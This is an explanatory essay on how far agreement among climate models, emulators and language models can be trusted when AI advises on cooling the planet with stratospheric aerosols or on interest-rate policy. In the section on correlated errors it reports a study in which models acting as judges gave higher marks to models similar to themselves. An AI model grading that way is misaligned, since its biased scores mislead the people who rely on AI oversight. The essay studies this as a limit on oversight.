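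CMIP7, the current phase, still has this problem. Its organisers have set up a first batch of experiments, the Assessment Fast Track, in time for the IPCC's next report. But centres still volunteer their models, so analysts will again have to work out which ones are related and how much weight to give each.

### From agreement to truth

Pirtle (2010) put the underlying question plainly: "what does it mean when climate models agree?" The biologist Richard Levins had offered an answer in 1966, when he wrote that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies". Every model is false somewhere, but if models with different false assumptions all give the same result, the result probably doesn't depend on any of those assumptions. One version of the argument goes like this:

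1. At least one of these models is probably right about whether the region will get drier.
2. All of them predict that it will.
3. So it probably will.

The conclusion follows from the premises, and anyone can check the second, but the first is harder to establish. Wendy Parker examined it in *When Climate Models Agree* (2011). She concluded that nobody had shown it to hold for the interesting predictions of the ensembles of the time, and that agreement among their models alone doesn't justify much more confidence in those predictions.

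A weaker version of the argument claims only that agreement is some evidence that the models are right. Suppose every model would predict drying if it were going to happen, and each would have a one-in-four chance of predicting it if it were not. If all the models make the same mistakes, their agreement multiplies the odds of drying by 4, just as a single model's prediction would. If they amount to three independent models, it multiplies the odds by 64. Agreement is evidence in both cases, but its strength depends largely on how independent the models are. Parker's objection seems right about agreement taken alone, but it doesn't rule out showing that the models are independent in a particular case.

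Another objection is that models may have structural errors. Stainforth and colleagues argued in *Confidence, Uncertainty and Decision-Support Relevance in Climate Predictions* (2007) that the range of an ensemble gives only a lower bound on how uncertain people should be, since better models might give results outside it. Thompson and Smith made the related point in *Escape from Model-Land* (2019) that a probability calculated within a set of models can be treated as a probability about the world only if someone judges how far the models can be trusted.

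In *Laplace's Demon and the Adventures of His Apprentices* (2014), Frigg and colleagues imagined a pond of fish whose population follows one equation, and a forecaster who uses a slightly different one. The forecaster knows the starting population almost exactly and runs the model many times to allow for the remaining uncertainty. The runs still end up giving high probability to populations that don't occur. More runs wouldn't help, because they would all use the same wrong equation.

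Winsberg and Goodwin replied in *The Adventures of Climate Science in the Sweet Land of Idle Arguments* (2016) that an example like the fish doesn't show that climate projections fail in the same way. That seems fair for global temperature, which the balance of incoming and outgoing energy keeps within limits. The fish example is a better warning about detailed forecasts, such as the probability of a given amount of rain in one county in 2080. The point about lower bounds applies to both kinds of projection.

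Elisabeth Lloyd gives the best-known defence of agreement as evidence in *Model Robustness as a Confirmatory Virtue* (2015) and earlier work. Climate models all include the heat-trapping effect of greenhouse gases but differ in how they treat clouds, oceans and much else. Lloyd argues that their agreement supports this shared core because separate observations and experiments support the parts of each model. For example, laboratory measurements of how carbon dioxide absorbs radiation don't depend on any climate model.

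According to Winsberg's *Philosophy and Climate Science* (2018), a further model, or another kind of evidence, helps to the extent that it can rule out a rival explanation for the result. If someone suspects that a predicted warming comes from a particular way of simulating clouds, a model with a quite different cloud scheme can settle whether it does, but ten more models with the same scheme can't.

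This defence works well for the claim that greenhouse gases warm the planet, which is supported by evidence from physics, thermometers and ancient climates. It works less well for the choice between two SAI strategies. Comparing models could still rule out some explanations, such as that a drop in tropical rainfall comes from one model's treatment of particles. But nobody has observed a sustained injection, so observations can't rule out the possibility that all the models get the stratosphere wrong. The same test is worth applying when researchers rerun a cooling plan in a second climate model, try an interest-rate rule in several models of the economy or pool forecasts from several epidemic teams.

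### When one AI model learns from another

An emulator is sometimes derived entirely from the model it agrees with. *Emulating the Forced Response of Climate Models with Generative Machine Learning* (Clyne, Kaltenborn and colleagues, 2026) describes an emulator trained on simulations from a single French climate model, IPSL-CM6A-LR. It reproduced that model's results for emission scenarios that were not in its training data. Treating the two as independent would count one model twice. The French family of models was also among those that warmed more than average in CMIP6, and a good emulator would reproduce that extra warming.

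*Spatiotemporal Pyramid Flow Matching for Climate Emulation* (Irvin, Han and colleagues, 2025) collects simulations from ten climate models, including 39 stratospheric aerosol injection (SAI) experiments. An emulator trained on simulations from all ten models depends less on the quirks of any one, but it cannot learn about a process that every model leaves out.

### Do language models make the same mistakes?

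Different developers train their language models on much of the same text and in similar ways. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models that both get a multiple-choice question wrong pick the same wrong answer. In one set of 71 models and about 14,000 questions, they did so 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had guessed randomly among the three wrong options. In a larger set of 349 models, where most questions had ten options, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for guessing. Errors were more alike between models from the same company, and between more accurate models, even those from different companies.

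*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend with a measure that corrects for accuracy. The correction matters because two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions. Goel and colleagues divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared models from different developers within each group. Models in the more accurate groups made more similar mistakes. In a separate test, nine models marked the answers of 39 others, and each gave higher marks to models similar to itself, even after allowing for their accuracy.

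Some of the errors that models share may not be real mistakes. In a small sample, *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found confident wrong answers shared by models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and it lists flawed questions among the possible causes. If the answer key is wrong, good models will all be marked wrong together. Capable models make few other mistakes, so faulty keys could account for part of the trend that Kim and Goel found. But when models share an answer that is tempting and really is wrong, their agreement misleads anyone who relies on it, whatever made the answer tempting.

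More recent studies use the formula from the climate example, usually counting each answer as right or wrong. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, and took the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked models to choose the better of two responses. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) is closer to policy advice because its 15 models estimated quantities.

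| Study | What the researchers combined | Error correlation | Worth in independent answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli | 9 models from seven families | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Hossain and colleagues | 5 small models, each with two prompts | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues | GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| *Shared Item-Level Error* | 30 estimates from different small models | 0.59 | 1.65 |
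| *Shared Item-Level Error* | 30 estimates from one small model | 0.91 | 1.1 |

The three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were the most accurate in the table, at 91 to 93% each, yet they made errors together 7.7 times as often as independent models would. When all nine of Kohli's models agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent models of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time.

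Correlated errors are harder to interpret in forecasts. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) found an average error correlation of 0.77 among three older models on 568 questions about future events. The paper defines error as the forecast minus the outcome, which is counted as 0 or 1. Two forecasters who always answered 50% would have a correlation of 1 on this measure, even if they shared no sources. Some of the 0.77 therefore comes from events that nobody could have predicted.

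Pairwise correlations can also miss the worst case, in which every model is wrong at once. For example, three models might each fail on half of the questions, with any two failing together on a quarter, as chance would predict. All three could then fail together on a quarter of the questions or on none, and the pairwise correlations would be the same. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) checked this with 67 models from 21 providers and found that they all failed on the same 5.2% of a set of maths problems, more than twice the rate that the pairwise correlations implied. That was only 17 problems, so the exact ratio is uncertain, but no vote among the models could have got any of them right.

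### What asking several models can add

Asking several models sometimes helps. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), agreement across different models was a better guide to the right answer than asking one model repeatedly. On one set of competition maths problems, it raised accuracy from 36.7% to 56.7%. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (Douven, 2026) cites an earlier study in which the combined forecasts of 12 models were statistically indistinguishable from those of 925 people. But that study had only 31 questions, so it could have missed a real difference.

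*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) put legal questions to 15 models and found that their majority vote was less accurate than the best single model (84.3% against 90.5%). This comparison somewhat understates the value of voting, because the researchers knew which model was best only after they had marked the answers. Governments choosing an SAI strategy would not know which model was best, and a vote would at least protect them from picking the worst one.

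At least one of the 15 models gave the right answer on 98.4% of the legal questions. Many of those answers were outvoted, but a lawyer reading the full list might have recognised them as right. Overseers may therefore learn more by collecting several models' different answers and objections than by counting votes. Disagreements can also help the specialists decide what to check, since two incompatible answers to a factual question can't both be right.

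The choice of models matters more than the number. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) found that 32 models were equivalent to about two independent votes on right-or-wrong questions. In panels of five or seven, replacing one or two of the strongest models with weaker but less similar ones made the panel slightly more accurate. *Hidden Clones* (2026) finds that voting by model family, much as Kuma and colleagues did for climate models, helps most when one family would otherwise dominate.

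Diversity among models doesn't guarantee accuracy. Hossain and colleagues tested a mixture of 11 strong and weak models that was equivalent to 3.8 independent ones. On one set of questions, the mixture's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three strong models alone. On another set, the mixture was right more often, 71.3% of the time compared with 68.0%. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of questions with known answers to choose the voting method.

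No such set exists for the choice of an SAI strategy. The governments could measure how often their models err together on questions about past eruptions or published simulations, but the correlation might be higher on a question nobody has answered. If five language models all recommend injecting at 15° and 30°, they may all be relying on the same few simulation papers, in which case their agreement adds little to what those papers already showed. The governments could instead give each model different evidence, such as satellite records of eruptions or simulations from separate families of climate models, and see whether the recommendation stays the same. If it did, they could at least rule out that all five were repeating one source.

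## Can an AI-designed plan to cool the planet be trusted?

A trial in the real stratosphere would be better evidence about stratospheric aerosol injection (SAI) than the simulations a language model could cite. Since 2010, climate scientists have disagreed about whether anyone could run such a trial without, in effect, deploying SAI. How well people can check an AI system's plan depends partly on whether such a trial is possible.

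### Could anyone test SAI on a small scale?

One of the two arguments against small tests is that they cannot show how much the particles would grow. An aircraft can release sulphur dioxide, the gas that forms the particles, and instruments can follow the plume through clean air for a few hours. In a continuing programme, however, the gas would enter air that already holds particles. Much of it would condense onto them and enlarge them. Large particles reflect less sunlight per tonne, so this growth affects how much sulphur is needed for a given amount of cooling. Observing it would require building up a lasting cloud, which winds would spread beyond the test region.

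The other part is that ordinary variations in the weather can hide the effect of a small test. Mount Pinatubo put about 20 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide into the stratosphere and measurably cooled the planet. Kasatochi, a volcano in Alaska, released about 1.5 million tonnes in 2008, and nobody could distinguish its effect on the climate from those variations. In simulations, injecting 5 million tonnes a year would cool the planet noticeably but also reduce summer rain in Africa and Asia. The experimenters would have to continue for about a decade, so on this view a test large enough to be informative is already a deployment.

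MacMynowski, Keith and colleagues (2011), in *Can we test geoengineering?*, answered the point about noise with numbers. They proposed switching the cooling on and off in a regular cycle and looking for changes in the climate that follow the same cycle. A slow drift in temperature could have many causes, but few of them would keep time with the injections. To estimate how long such a test would take, they dimmed and brightened the sun in a climate model, over cycles of 2 to 64 years, and compared the response with the model's natural variability. The result is a simple trade-off:

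relative error = 1 / (s × u × √N).

Here *u* is the strength of the test in watts per square metre, *N* is its length in years, and *s* measures how clearly a quantity stands out from the noise after one year at a strength of 1 watt. A test at half the strength must last four times as long to reach the same accuracy. The table applies the formula to a test of 1 watt, which is about a quarter of the cooling needed to offset a doubling of carbon dioxide.

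| Quantity | s | Years for a 50% error | Years for a 25% error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global temperature | 0.83 | 6 | 23 |
| Rainfall over all land | 0.66 | 9 | 37 |
| Temperature over India | 0.33 | 37 | 147 |
| Rainfall over India | 0.27 | 55 | 219 |

A test could rule out some bad surprises sooner. After ten years at only 0.4 watts, scientists could be 90% confident that the temperature response to a full-sized programme would exceed their estimate by no more than 1.5°C. This bound is loose, and it relies on a model to extrapolate from short cycles to lasting change.

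The reply does not rebut the point about particles. MacMynowski and colleagues simulated a dimmer sun without including particles, and they treat particle growth as a separate problem. They also accept that "sub-scale deployment" would be an accurate name for a test of this size. Short cycles would reveal only fast climate responses, such as changes in clouds and snow, and would miss slow changes in ocean circulation. Still, a test well below full strength could show something about the overall global temperature response. It wouldn't settle which latitudes to inject at, because that choice depends heavily on regional rainfall, which takes generations to measure accurately.

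### Volcanoes and sudden stops

Large volcanic eruptions are the closest precedent for stratospheric aerosol injection (SAI), but they can mislead people about its effect on rain. In one climate model, Indian rainfall changed up to seven times as much per degree of global temperature change under a two-year cycle as under slow, lasting change. The monsoon depends on the temperature contrast between land and ocean, and land cools faster. An AI system that had learned about SAI mainly from eruptions might therefore predict too much drying, and a reviewer who scored it on past eruptions would mark the exaggerated prediction as correct. Eruptions are a better check on how well a model simulates the particles.

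Ending a programme is a separate problem. The particles fall out of the stratosphere within a year or two, while much of the carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries. If the injections stopped suddenly, the warming they had masked would return much faster than it would have built up without SAI, leaving farmers and ecosystems little time to adapt. The shock would be small after a brief, weak test, but would grow with every year that governments kept emitting greenhouse gases while SAI masked the effect.

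People who find that an automated system has been giving bad advice can usually switch it off. To stop following an SAI plan, they would need a replacement ready or a schedule for reducing the injections gradually. Companies and workers who depended on the programme might also lobby to keep it going. An overseer should therefore ask for an exit schedule along with any injection plan, and have somebody simulate both.

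### A research programme modelled on drug trials

In September 2026 Reflective, an organisation that works on SAI research, published a plan for collecting the missing evidence. Gruener (2026), in *A Plan to Answer the Sunlight Reflection Question*, says that it borrows the logic of clinical trials. Researchers learn what they can at one scale before moving to a larger one, and they can stop at checkpoints on the way. Reflective's *SAI Research Roadmap* gives these figures, where the last column refers to uncertainty about how much cooling each tonne would produce:

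| Phase | Main question | Time | Cost | Estimated cut in uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0: foundations | What can existing evidence show? | 2–3 years | $30–75 million | Not given |
| 1: particles | How do particles form and grow? | 4–8 years | $70–150 million | About 25% |
| 2: distribution | Where do winds carry them? | 4–11 years | $270 million–$1.14 billion | About 66% |
| 3: monitored cooling | Does the climate respond as predicted? | Ongoing | Not yet known | Not given |

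Reaching a decision on whether to begin monitored cooling would therefore take 10 to 22 years and cost $370 million to $1.36 billion. Gruener calls the lower figures minimums because they depend on the money arriving soon and on teams working in parallel wherever they can.

The amount of cooling per tonne is highly uncertain. According to Reflective's *Methodology*, recent climate models give between 0.07 and 0.17°C of cooling for each million tonnes injected per year. If cooling is proportional to the amount injected, governments that wanted 1°C of cooling would need to inject between 6 and 14 million tonnes a year.

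The estimated reductions are rough. For Phase 1, Reflective attributes about 40% of the variation between models to particle size and expects the experiment to resolve about 60% of that, or 24% of the total. If "variation" means statistical variance, the spread of the estimates would narrow by only about 13%, because spread is the square root of variance (√0.76 is about 0.87). For Phase 2, Reflective compared simulations that inject sulphur with simulations that dim the sun instead, so that particles play no part. The models' results were about two-thirds closer together with a dimmed sun. Reflective treats two-thirds as an upper limit on the reduction the experiment could achieve.

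Both estimates are based on how much models disagree, but an experiment might show that all the models were wrong. Reflective's staff make a similar point in SRM360's *Towards a roadmap for sunlight reflection research*, where they also describe their uncertainty ratings as subjective. In Reflective's *About the roadmap*, the checkpoints depend on these ratings. Every uncertainty rated high must fall to medium before Phase 2, and every remaining uncertainty must be low before monitored cooling. Reflective wants independent stakeholders to agree on the final criteria and how to judge them, which seems essential if the ratings are subjective.

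The comparison with drug trials fails at an important step. Phase 2 would release about 250 tonnes of sulphur dioxide a day for a season, or roughly 25,000 tonnes in total. That is about a sixtieth of what the Kasatochi eruption released without measurably affecting the climate. The experiment could show how the particles grow and travel, which would partly answer the first objection to small tests. But the climate's response would become visible only in Phase 3, which Reflective likens to monitoring a drug after its approval. A drug normally reaches that stage only after trials have compared treated patients with untreated ones, whereas SAI would reach it with simulations in place of those trials.

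### Emulators in unfamiliar conditions

An AI system that searches thousands of plans would probably test them in an emulator. A central difficulty in using AI for climate, according to *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* (2026), is whether the models respond reliably to forcings that were not in their training data. A forcing is an outside influence on the planet's heat balance, such as carbon dioxide or a layer of reflective particles.

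Emulators cannot be tested on future weather, so Stanley-Clamp, Christensen and colleagues (2026) used the seasons as a substitute in *No Epoch Like the Present*. To check whether the substitution works, they first trained up to 200 small neural networks to estimate monthly rainfall. They trained each design on the cooler season and tested it on the warmer one, then trained it again on 1979 to 1988 and tested it on 2019 to 2025. Designs that performed better across the change of season also tended to perform better across four decades of climate change. The relationship was statistically significant in three of the four regions.

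They then used the seasonal test on seven designs of emulator for clouds and other processes too small for a climate model to calculate directly. They trained 336 models, each on one season in one region, and tested them 1,008 times on other seasons. Some seasons are harder to predict than others, so they divided each model's error by the error of a model trained on the test season itself. This ratio tended to be larger when the test season was less like the training season. For radiation reaching the ground, a simple physical formula with 38 adjustable numbers lost the least accuracy when the season changed, although it was the least accurate in familiar conditions.

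A change of season is probably still an easier test for an emulator than stratospheric aerosol injection (SAI), which would combine dimmer sunlight, high carbon dioxide and a heated stratosphere in a way that no season does. Good seasonal scores should therefore be a minimum requirement for any emulator used to choose injection latitudes.

Training data can add to the problem. Standard emissions scenarios change greenhouse gases and particle pollution together, so an emulator may not learn what each does alone. Womack, Bouabid and colleagues used an optimiser to design a more informative scenario in *Optimal scenario design for climate emulation* (2026). An emulator trained on that single scenario outperformed one trained on six standard ones. They included a version of geoengineering only as a stress test, because their simple climate model treats sulphur as short-lived pollution in the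 lower atmosphere.

Henn and colleagues left carbon dioxide out of the inputs when they compared AI models. Because carbon dioxide rises steadily, a model can use it to infer the date and memorise when past events such as El Niños happened, instead of learning what causes them. Without it, however, the models receive information about global warming only through the ocean surface. Given a cool ocean, such a model will simulate the climate that used to accompany a cool ocean, even if the aim is to study a world with stratospheric aerosol injection and twice the carbon dioxide.

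Some emulators do better outside their training data. Clyne and colleagues gave theirs greenhouse gases, particles and ozone as inputs, and it stayed consistent with the climate model it imitates even in a scenario where carbon dioxide rises above the highest level in its training data in about 2081. But they had also used that scenario to choose between designs, so it was a weaker test. They kept only one scenario entirely separate, in which carbon dioxide peaks around mid-century and then falls. None of the scenarios included SAI.

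Irvin and colleagues tested whether an emulator trained on SAI simulations from other climate models could reproduce one from a British model, UKESM1-0-LL. Its error was 0.727, compared with 0.883 for an older type of network. On a standard scenario from the same British model, the emulator's error was 0.561, so its error on SAI was about 30% larger. Its global averages were close to the British model's for most of the century but less accurate at the start. This is a good result, given that the emulator had never seen SAI runs from that model, but the researchers supplied a map of how much sunlight the particles would block. The emulator therefore did not have to predict how injected sulphur turns into a reflective layer, and much of the disagreement between climate models comes from that step.

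*Climate Intervention Analysis using AI Model Guided by Statistical Physics Principles* (2023) describes an earlier emulator for brightening clouds over the sea, another proposed way to cool the planet. The rainfall changes from its best version had a correlation of 0.51 with those from a climate model, so they accounted for only about a quarter of the variation from place to place.

Sometimes there isn't even a detailed simulation to check an AI's output against. Dong, Hurrell and Barnes (2026), in *Precipitation diffusion downscaling and application to out-of-distribution simulations*, trained a neural network to add local detail to coarse maps of rainfall. They trained it on simulations without SAI, then applied it to coarse simulations with SAI. The results suggest that SAI could nearly halve the expected increase in rainfall on the wettest day of the year, averaged across the contiguous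 United States. The researchers could check that the network produced realistic rainfall for past decades, but they had no detailed version of the SAI simulations to check the new maps against. An official using those maps to plan flood defences would have to trust that the network still works under SAI.

### The same warming removed, with different rain

Dubey and colleagues, whose optimiser cooled five bands of sea on a planet with oceans 4°C too warm, produced a specific plan that an overseer can examine. At each place on land, let *d* be the difference between the temperature under the plan and the original temperature. The optimiser looked for the smallest value of

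(average of d)² + β × (variance of d across the land),

plus small penalties for strong cooling and for sudden changes. With β = 0, only the average counts. With β = 0.5, the pattern counts too. If half of the land were 2°C too warm and the other half 2°C too cold, the first version would give a perfect score of 0, while the second would give 0.5 × 4 = 2.

The two goals led to different plans:

| Band of sea | Cooling to restore the average | Cooling to restore the pattern |
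|---|---|---|
| 45° north | 3.7°C | 5.4°C |
| 20° north | 3.6°C | 3.6°C |
| Equator | 4.4°C | 3.2°C |
| 20° south | 2.6°C | 3.3°C |
| 45° south | 1.6°C | 3.8°C |

The plan for the average removed 93.2% of the warming over land and the plan for the pattern removed 92.3%, but only the plan for the average dried the equatorial rain belt. The belt forms where warm, moist air rises, and strong cooling of the sea underneath suppresses that rise. In another experiment, the researchers limited the optimiser to three bands. It still removed about three-quarters of the average warming, but rainfall over land was no closer to normal than with no intervention.

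Restoring the pattern of temperature may not always restore rainfall. Dubey and colleagues cite earlier simulations of SAI in which researchers targeted the global average temperature and two coarse measures of its pattern. Rainfall did not recover until researchers targeted it too. The results may differ because a full map of land temperature is a better target than two coarse measures, or because the studies used different methods to cool the planet.

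### Is the optimiser better than a simple plan?

An optimised plan should at least do better than cooling all five bands equally, which anyone could suggest. Dubey and colleagues scored each plan by how many times it reduced the squared error over land. With the same total amount of cooling, the optimised plan scored 27.4 for temperature and 9.8 for rainfall, while equal cooling scored 20.8 and 6.9. Squaring makes the advantage look larger. After taking square roots, the optimised plan left 19% of the original temperature error and 32% of the rainfall error, while equal cooling left 22% and 38%. A stronger uniform plan, with 4°C of cooling in every band, used more total cooling than the optimised plan but did worse on all four quantities the researchers measured.

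The optimiser had also adjusted the bands every eight days, with a clear seasonal cycle in some of them. But holding each band at its average value gave almost the same scores, so reviewers can write the whole plan as five numbers and try it in any suitable climate model without running the optimiser.

The experiment was easier than the real problem in one respect, because the researchers warmed the planet only by warming the sea and the optimiser cooled it only by cooling the sea. Cooling every patch of ocean by exactly 4°C would therefore restore the original climate, including rainfall. The five bands can't quite do that, because they overlap in the tropics and fade towards the poles. The optimiser probably achieved part of its result by compensating for this uneven coverage. When the researchers used seven bands, which covered more of the ocean, the temperature score rose 2.7 times.

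Another result suggests that the problem could be solved even with inaccurate calculations. The optimiser's calculations become unreliable beyond about two weeks, yet a version that used 30-day steps still removed 95% of the average warming. Real SAI would leave the extra carbon dioxide in the air and counter its effects in a different way, so it could not cancel them exactly.

### Does the plan work in other models?

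Dubey and colleagues designed the plan in JAX-GCM, a physics-based model, and then replayed it unchanged in two others. NeuralGCM combines physical equations with learned components, and LUCIE is an emulator trained on a reconstruction of past weather. The replays lasted one year because NeuralGCM becomes unstable beyond that. The table converts their scores into the share of the original error that remained, so 100% means no improvement. "Equal" means 4°C of cooling in every band.

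| Model | Temperature, optimised | Temperature, equal | Rainfall, optimised | Rainfall, equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JAX-GCM | 20% | 24% | 37% | 44% |
| NeuralGCM | 21% | 31% | 71% | 95% |
| LUCIE | 66% | 112% | 75% | 100% |

The optimised plan beat equal cooling in every model, which is evidence that the optimiser did not merely exploit a quirk of JAX-GCM. But much of the rainfall benefit disappeared in the other two models, where more than 70% of the rainfall error remained.

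The agreement on temperature between JAX-GCM and NeuralGCM is also weaker evidence than it looks, because they share a dynamical core, the part of a model that calculates how air moves. The researchers also ran the optimiser separately in each model. With the pattern goal, the plan from NeuralGCM was like the original, with the strongest cooling at 45° north, but the plan from LUCIE had the strongest cooling at 20° north and south and the weakest at 45° north.

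There is an independent reason to distrust LUCIE. When the oceans warmed by 4°C, land warmed by only 1.8°C in LUCIE, compared with 3.8°C in JAX-GCM and 3.9°C in NeuralGCM. Dubey and colleagues connect this to a known weakness of purely data-driven emulators over land. It is fair to discount LUCIE for this reason, but then the only remaining support for the plan's latitudes comes from a close relative of the model that produced the plan. Dubey and colleagues also cite a study in which two versions of one climate model produced substantially different strategies for the same SAI goals.

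For the other goal, restoring average land temperature, all three models concentrated the cooling on the equator, as in the plan that dried the rain belt in JAX-GCM. Running more models would not have revealed the mistake, because it was in the goal people had given them.

No model in the comparison contained aerosols or an ocean that could respond, so the replays could not show how particles would spread from an injection site and heat the stratosphere, or how the ocean would adjust over decades.

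### What could an overseer conclude?

An AI adviser might tell a group of governments that this plan removes 92% of the warming over land. Even if the overseer accepted that as a correct report of the simulation, they could still learn very little from it about whether to inject particles.

The lesson about goals is the safest to act on, because a single example can establish it, even if that example isn't realistic in every detail. An overseer could reasonably refuse to consider any plan that its designers judged only by average temperature.

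The recommended latitudes are much less certain. The plan specifies degrees of sea cooling, not tonnes of sulphur, and no one has shown that any set of injections could cool the sea by 5.4°C at 45° north and 3.2°C at the equator. Winds would carry particles away from where aircraft released them. Phase 2 of Reflective's programme would measure that movement, but it is years away.

In the meantime, the overseer could ask for a more demanding simulation. Researchers would first need to find the injections that come closest to producing the proposed cooling. They could then test those injections, without further tuning, in several full climate models from different families that simulate the particles and the ocean's response. Before seeing any results, they should decide which effects on rainfall, ozone and regional temperature would count against the plan. They should compare the plan with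 equal cooling and with the simple feedback rules that already control injections in many SAI simulations. They should also simulate a sudden stop to the injections.

If the AI-designed plan did worse in that comparison, the governments could reject it without losing much. If it did better, it would be worth considering, but the governments would still have to decide separately whether to start injecting and how gradually. Even then, they would not know how much sulphur to buy, because the climate models used to choose the plan would still give estimates of the cooling from each tonne that differ by more than a factor of two.

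## How is AI advice on economic policy judged?

Unlike a planner of SAI, an AI system that advises a central bank can learn from a long record of past decisions. But some patterns in that record hold only as long as the central bank keeps behaving as it did, which is the problem the Lucas critique describes.

### A pattern that breaks when someone uses it

Robert Lucas made the argument in *Econometric Policy Evaluation: A Critique* (1976). A small invented economy shows how it works. Unemployment there, in per cent, depends on whether inflation surprises people:

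unemployment = 5 − 0.5 × (inflation − expected inflation).

If prices rise faster than workers expected when they agreed their wages, labour costs firms less in real terms and they hire more. For decades the central bank has aimed for 2% inflation and missed by a percentage point or two in either direction, so everybody expects 2%. An AI system trained on those decades finds that unemployment was 5% in years with 2% inflation and 4% in years with 4% inflation. The pattern is real and would pass any hindcast on this record. The system therefore advises the bank to aim for 4% inflation permanently.

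In the first year unemployment falls to 4%, as predicted. Then workers notice the new policy and ask for wages that allow for 4% inflation. Once expected inflation matches actual inflation, unemployment goes back to 5%, with inflation twice as high as before. The training data didn't show this effect because expected inflation had been 2% throughout, so more data from the same decades wouldn't have helped.

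The record is still useful for ordinary decisions. If the bank has raised rates by a quarter of a point dozens of times, another such rise gives people little reason to change how they form expectations. Past patterns are a worse guide to the effects of a new inflation target or a promise to hold rates down for years.

### What policy surprises can measure

Even the effect of an ordinary interest rate rise is hard to infer from historical data. Central banks raise rates when they expect inflation, so high rates and high inflation often occur together, and a naive learner could conclude that high rates cause inflation. To avoid this mistake, economists look for rate changes made for reasons other than expected inflation.

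Sometimes an institution provides a natural experiment. Hong Kong ties its currency to the US dollar, so its interest rates largely follow American decisions whether or not they suit Hong Kong. Economists can study what these rate changes do to the local economy, though they still have to allow for events that affect both places at once.

Another method measures how the prices of interest-rate futures change in the half-hour around a central bank's announcement. The prices beforehand reflect what traders expect, and little other news arrives in that time, so economists treat a jump as the unexpected part of the policy. They then look at inflation and output over the following months. However, a surprise rise in rates may also reveal that the bank is more optimistic about the economy than traders were. Jarociński and Karadi (2020) used share prices to separate the policy surprise from this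 news about the economy. An unexpected rise in rates normally pushes shares down, so if shares go up instead, the good news probably had the larger effect.

These methods estimate the average effect of a small departure from what the bank usually does. The estimates are a useful check on an AI adviser's model of the economy. If inflation falls within weeks of a rate rise in the adviser's simulation, but the estimates suggest it takes a year or more, the simulation needs explaining. But every surprise in the record was a departure from the bank's old habits, so the estimates can't show what would happen if those habits changed. They also can't determine how much unemployment is worth accepting to bring inflation down.

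Researchers who want to score a whole recommendation have therefore used indirect tests. They compare the AI system's choices with a real committee's, have the system set policy in a simulated economy, or check whether its advice still works when they change the simulation.

### Agreement with the committee

Kazinnik and Sinclair simulated the Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC), which sets US interest rates, using twelve copies of GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model. They gave each copy a member's biography and known leanings. Each copy received economic data as it stood at the time, before later revisions, and gave a preferred rate. The copies discussed the economy and then the rate, the chair proposed a figure, and they voted.

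Before each meeting, the researchers reset the simulation to the actual interest rate, previous statement and membership, which makes the task easier because a mistake at one meeting cannot carry over to the next. The Fed left the rate unchanged at about two-thirds of the 218 meetings in the backtest, so always guessing "no change" would have produced an average error of only 12.6 basis points. The table gives the comparisons, with errors in basis points. The Taylor rule is a formula that sets the rate from inflation and the amount of slack in the economy.

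| Method | Error, all 218 meetings | Correct on rise, cut or hold | Error, 74 meetings with a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated committee | 8.3 | 90.8% | 12.8 |
| Same opinions, combined by formula | 7.5 | 93.1% | 13.6 |
| No change | 12.6 | 66.1% | 37.0 |
| Taylor rule | 39.6 | 28.4% | 35.0 |

When the Fed changes rates, the simulated committee predicts far better than a forecast of "no change". Its discussion does not improve its accuracy, since a voting formula applied to the members' opening opinions had a slightly smaller average error. The discussion does increase agreement. Removing either the round on the economy or the chair's opening remarks raised dissent by roughly 40%. An overseer who found the transcript of the debate persuasive would therefore have learned little about whether the rate was a good prediction.

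An earlier version gave the opposite result, with discussion appearing to cut the error by 29% compared with the formula. Holm-Hadulla (2026) commented on that version in *Discussion of FOMC in Silico* for a European Central Bank (ECB) conference in March. By July, the advantage had disappeared.

Holm-Hadulla also noted that accuracy was "much lower" in the unconditional test, which lacks the reset before each meeting. Another comment was that the simulation leaves out other decisions a real committee makes, namely what to say about future rates and whether to buy bonds. The formula relies on the fact that the middle member's preference can beat any alternative when members vote only on the level of the rate. When they decide several things at once, there may be no option that beats all the others. The simulated members also all receive the same information, whereas real members read different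 sources and may disagree about the facts as well as about what to do.

Financial markets are a tougher comparison than any in the table. Fortune (2026) reported on a study of Kalshi, a market where people bet on future events. The study found that on the day before every Fed meeting since 2022, Kalshi's traders had correctly picked the most likely outcome. The simulated committee did worst during the rate rises of 2022 and 2023, when it came within 25 basis points of the Fed at only 61.5% of meetings. It tended to predict a half-point rise when the Fed raised rates by three-quarters of a point.

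### Had the model already read the answers?

GPT-4o's training data runs to October 2023, so it probably covers most of the decisions in the backtest. This overlap, called training-data leakage, means that a good score may reflect memory. Kazinnik and Sinclair cite a Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco paper in which ChatGPT's inflation forecasts looked competitive in backtests but became inaccurate when it forecast the actual future.

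They therefore asked GPT-4o to recall each Fed decision without giving it any economic data, and it recalled 97.2% of them. But the simulation's average error was similar for the 196 meetings before the cutoff (8.2 basis points) and the 22 after it (9.1). Nine of its ten largest errors were for meetings whose results the model could recall, including the emergency cut of March 2020. If the simulation had been copying from memory, it should have predicted those results accurately.

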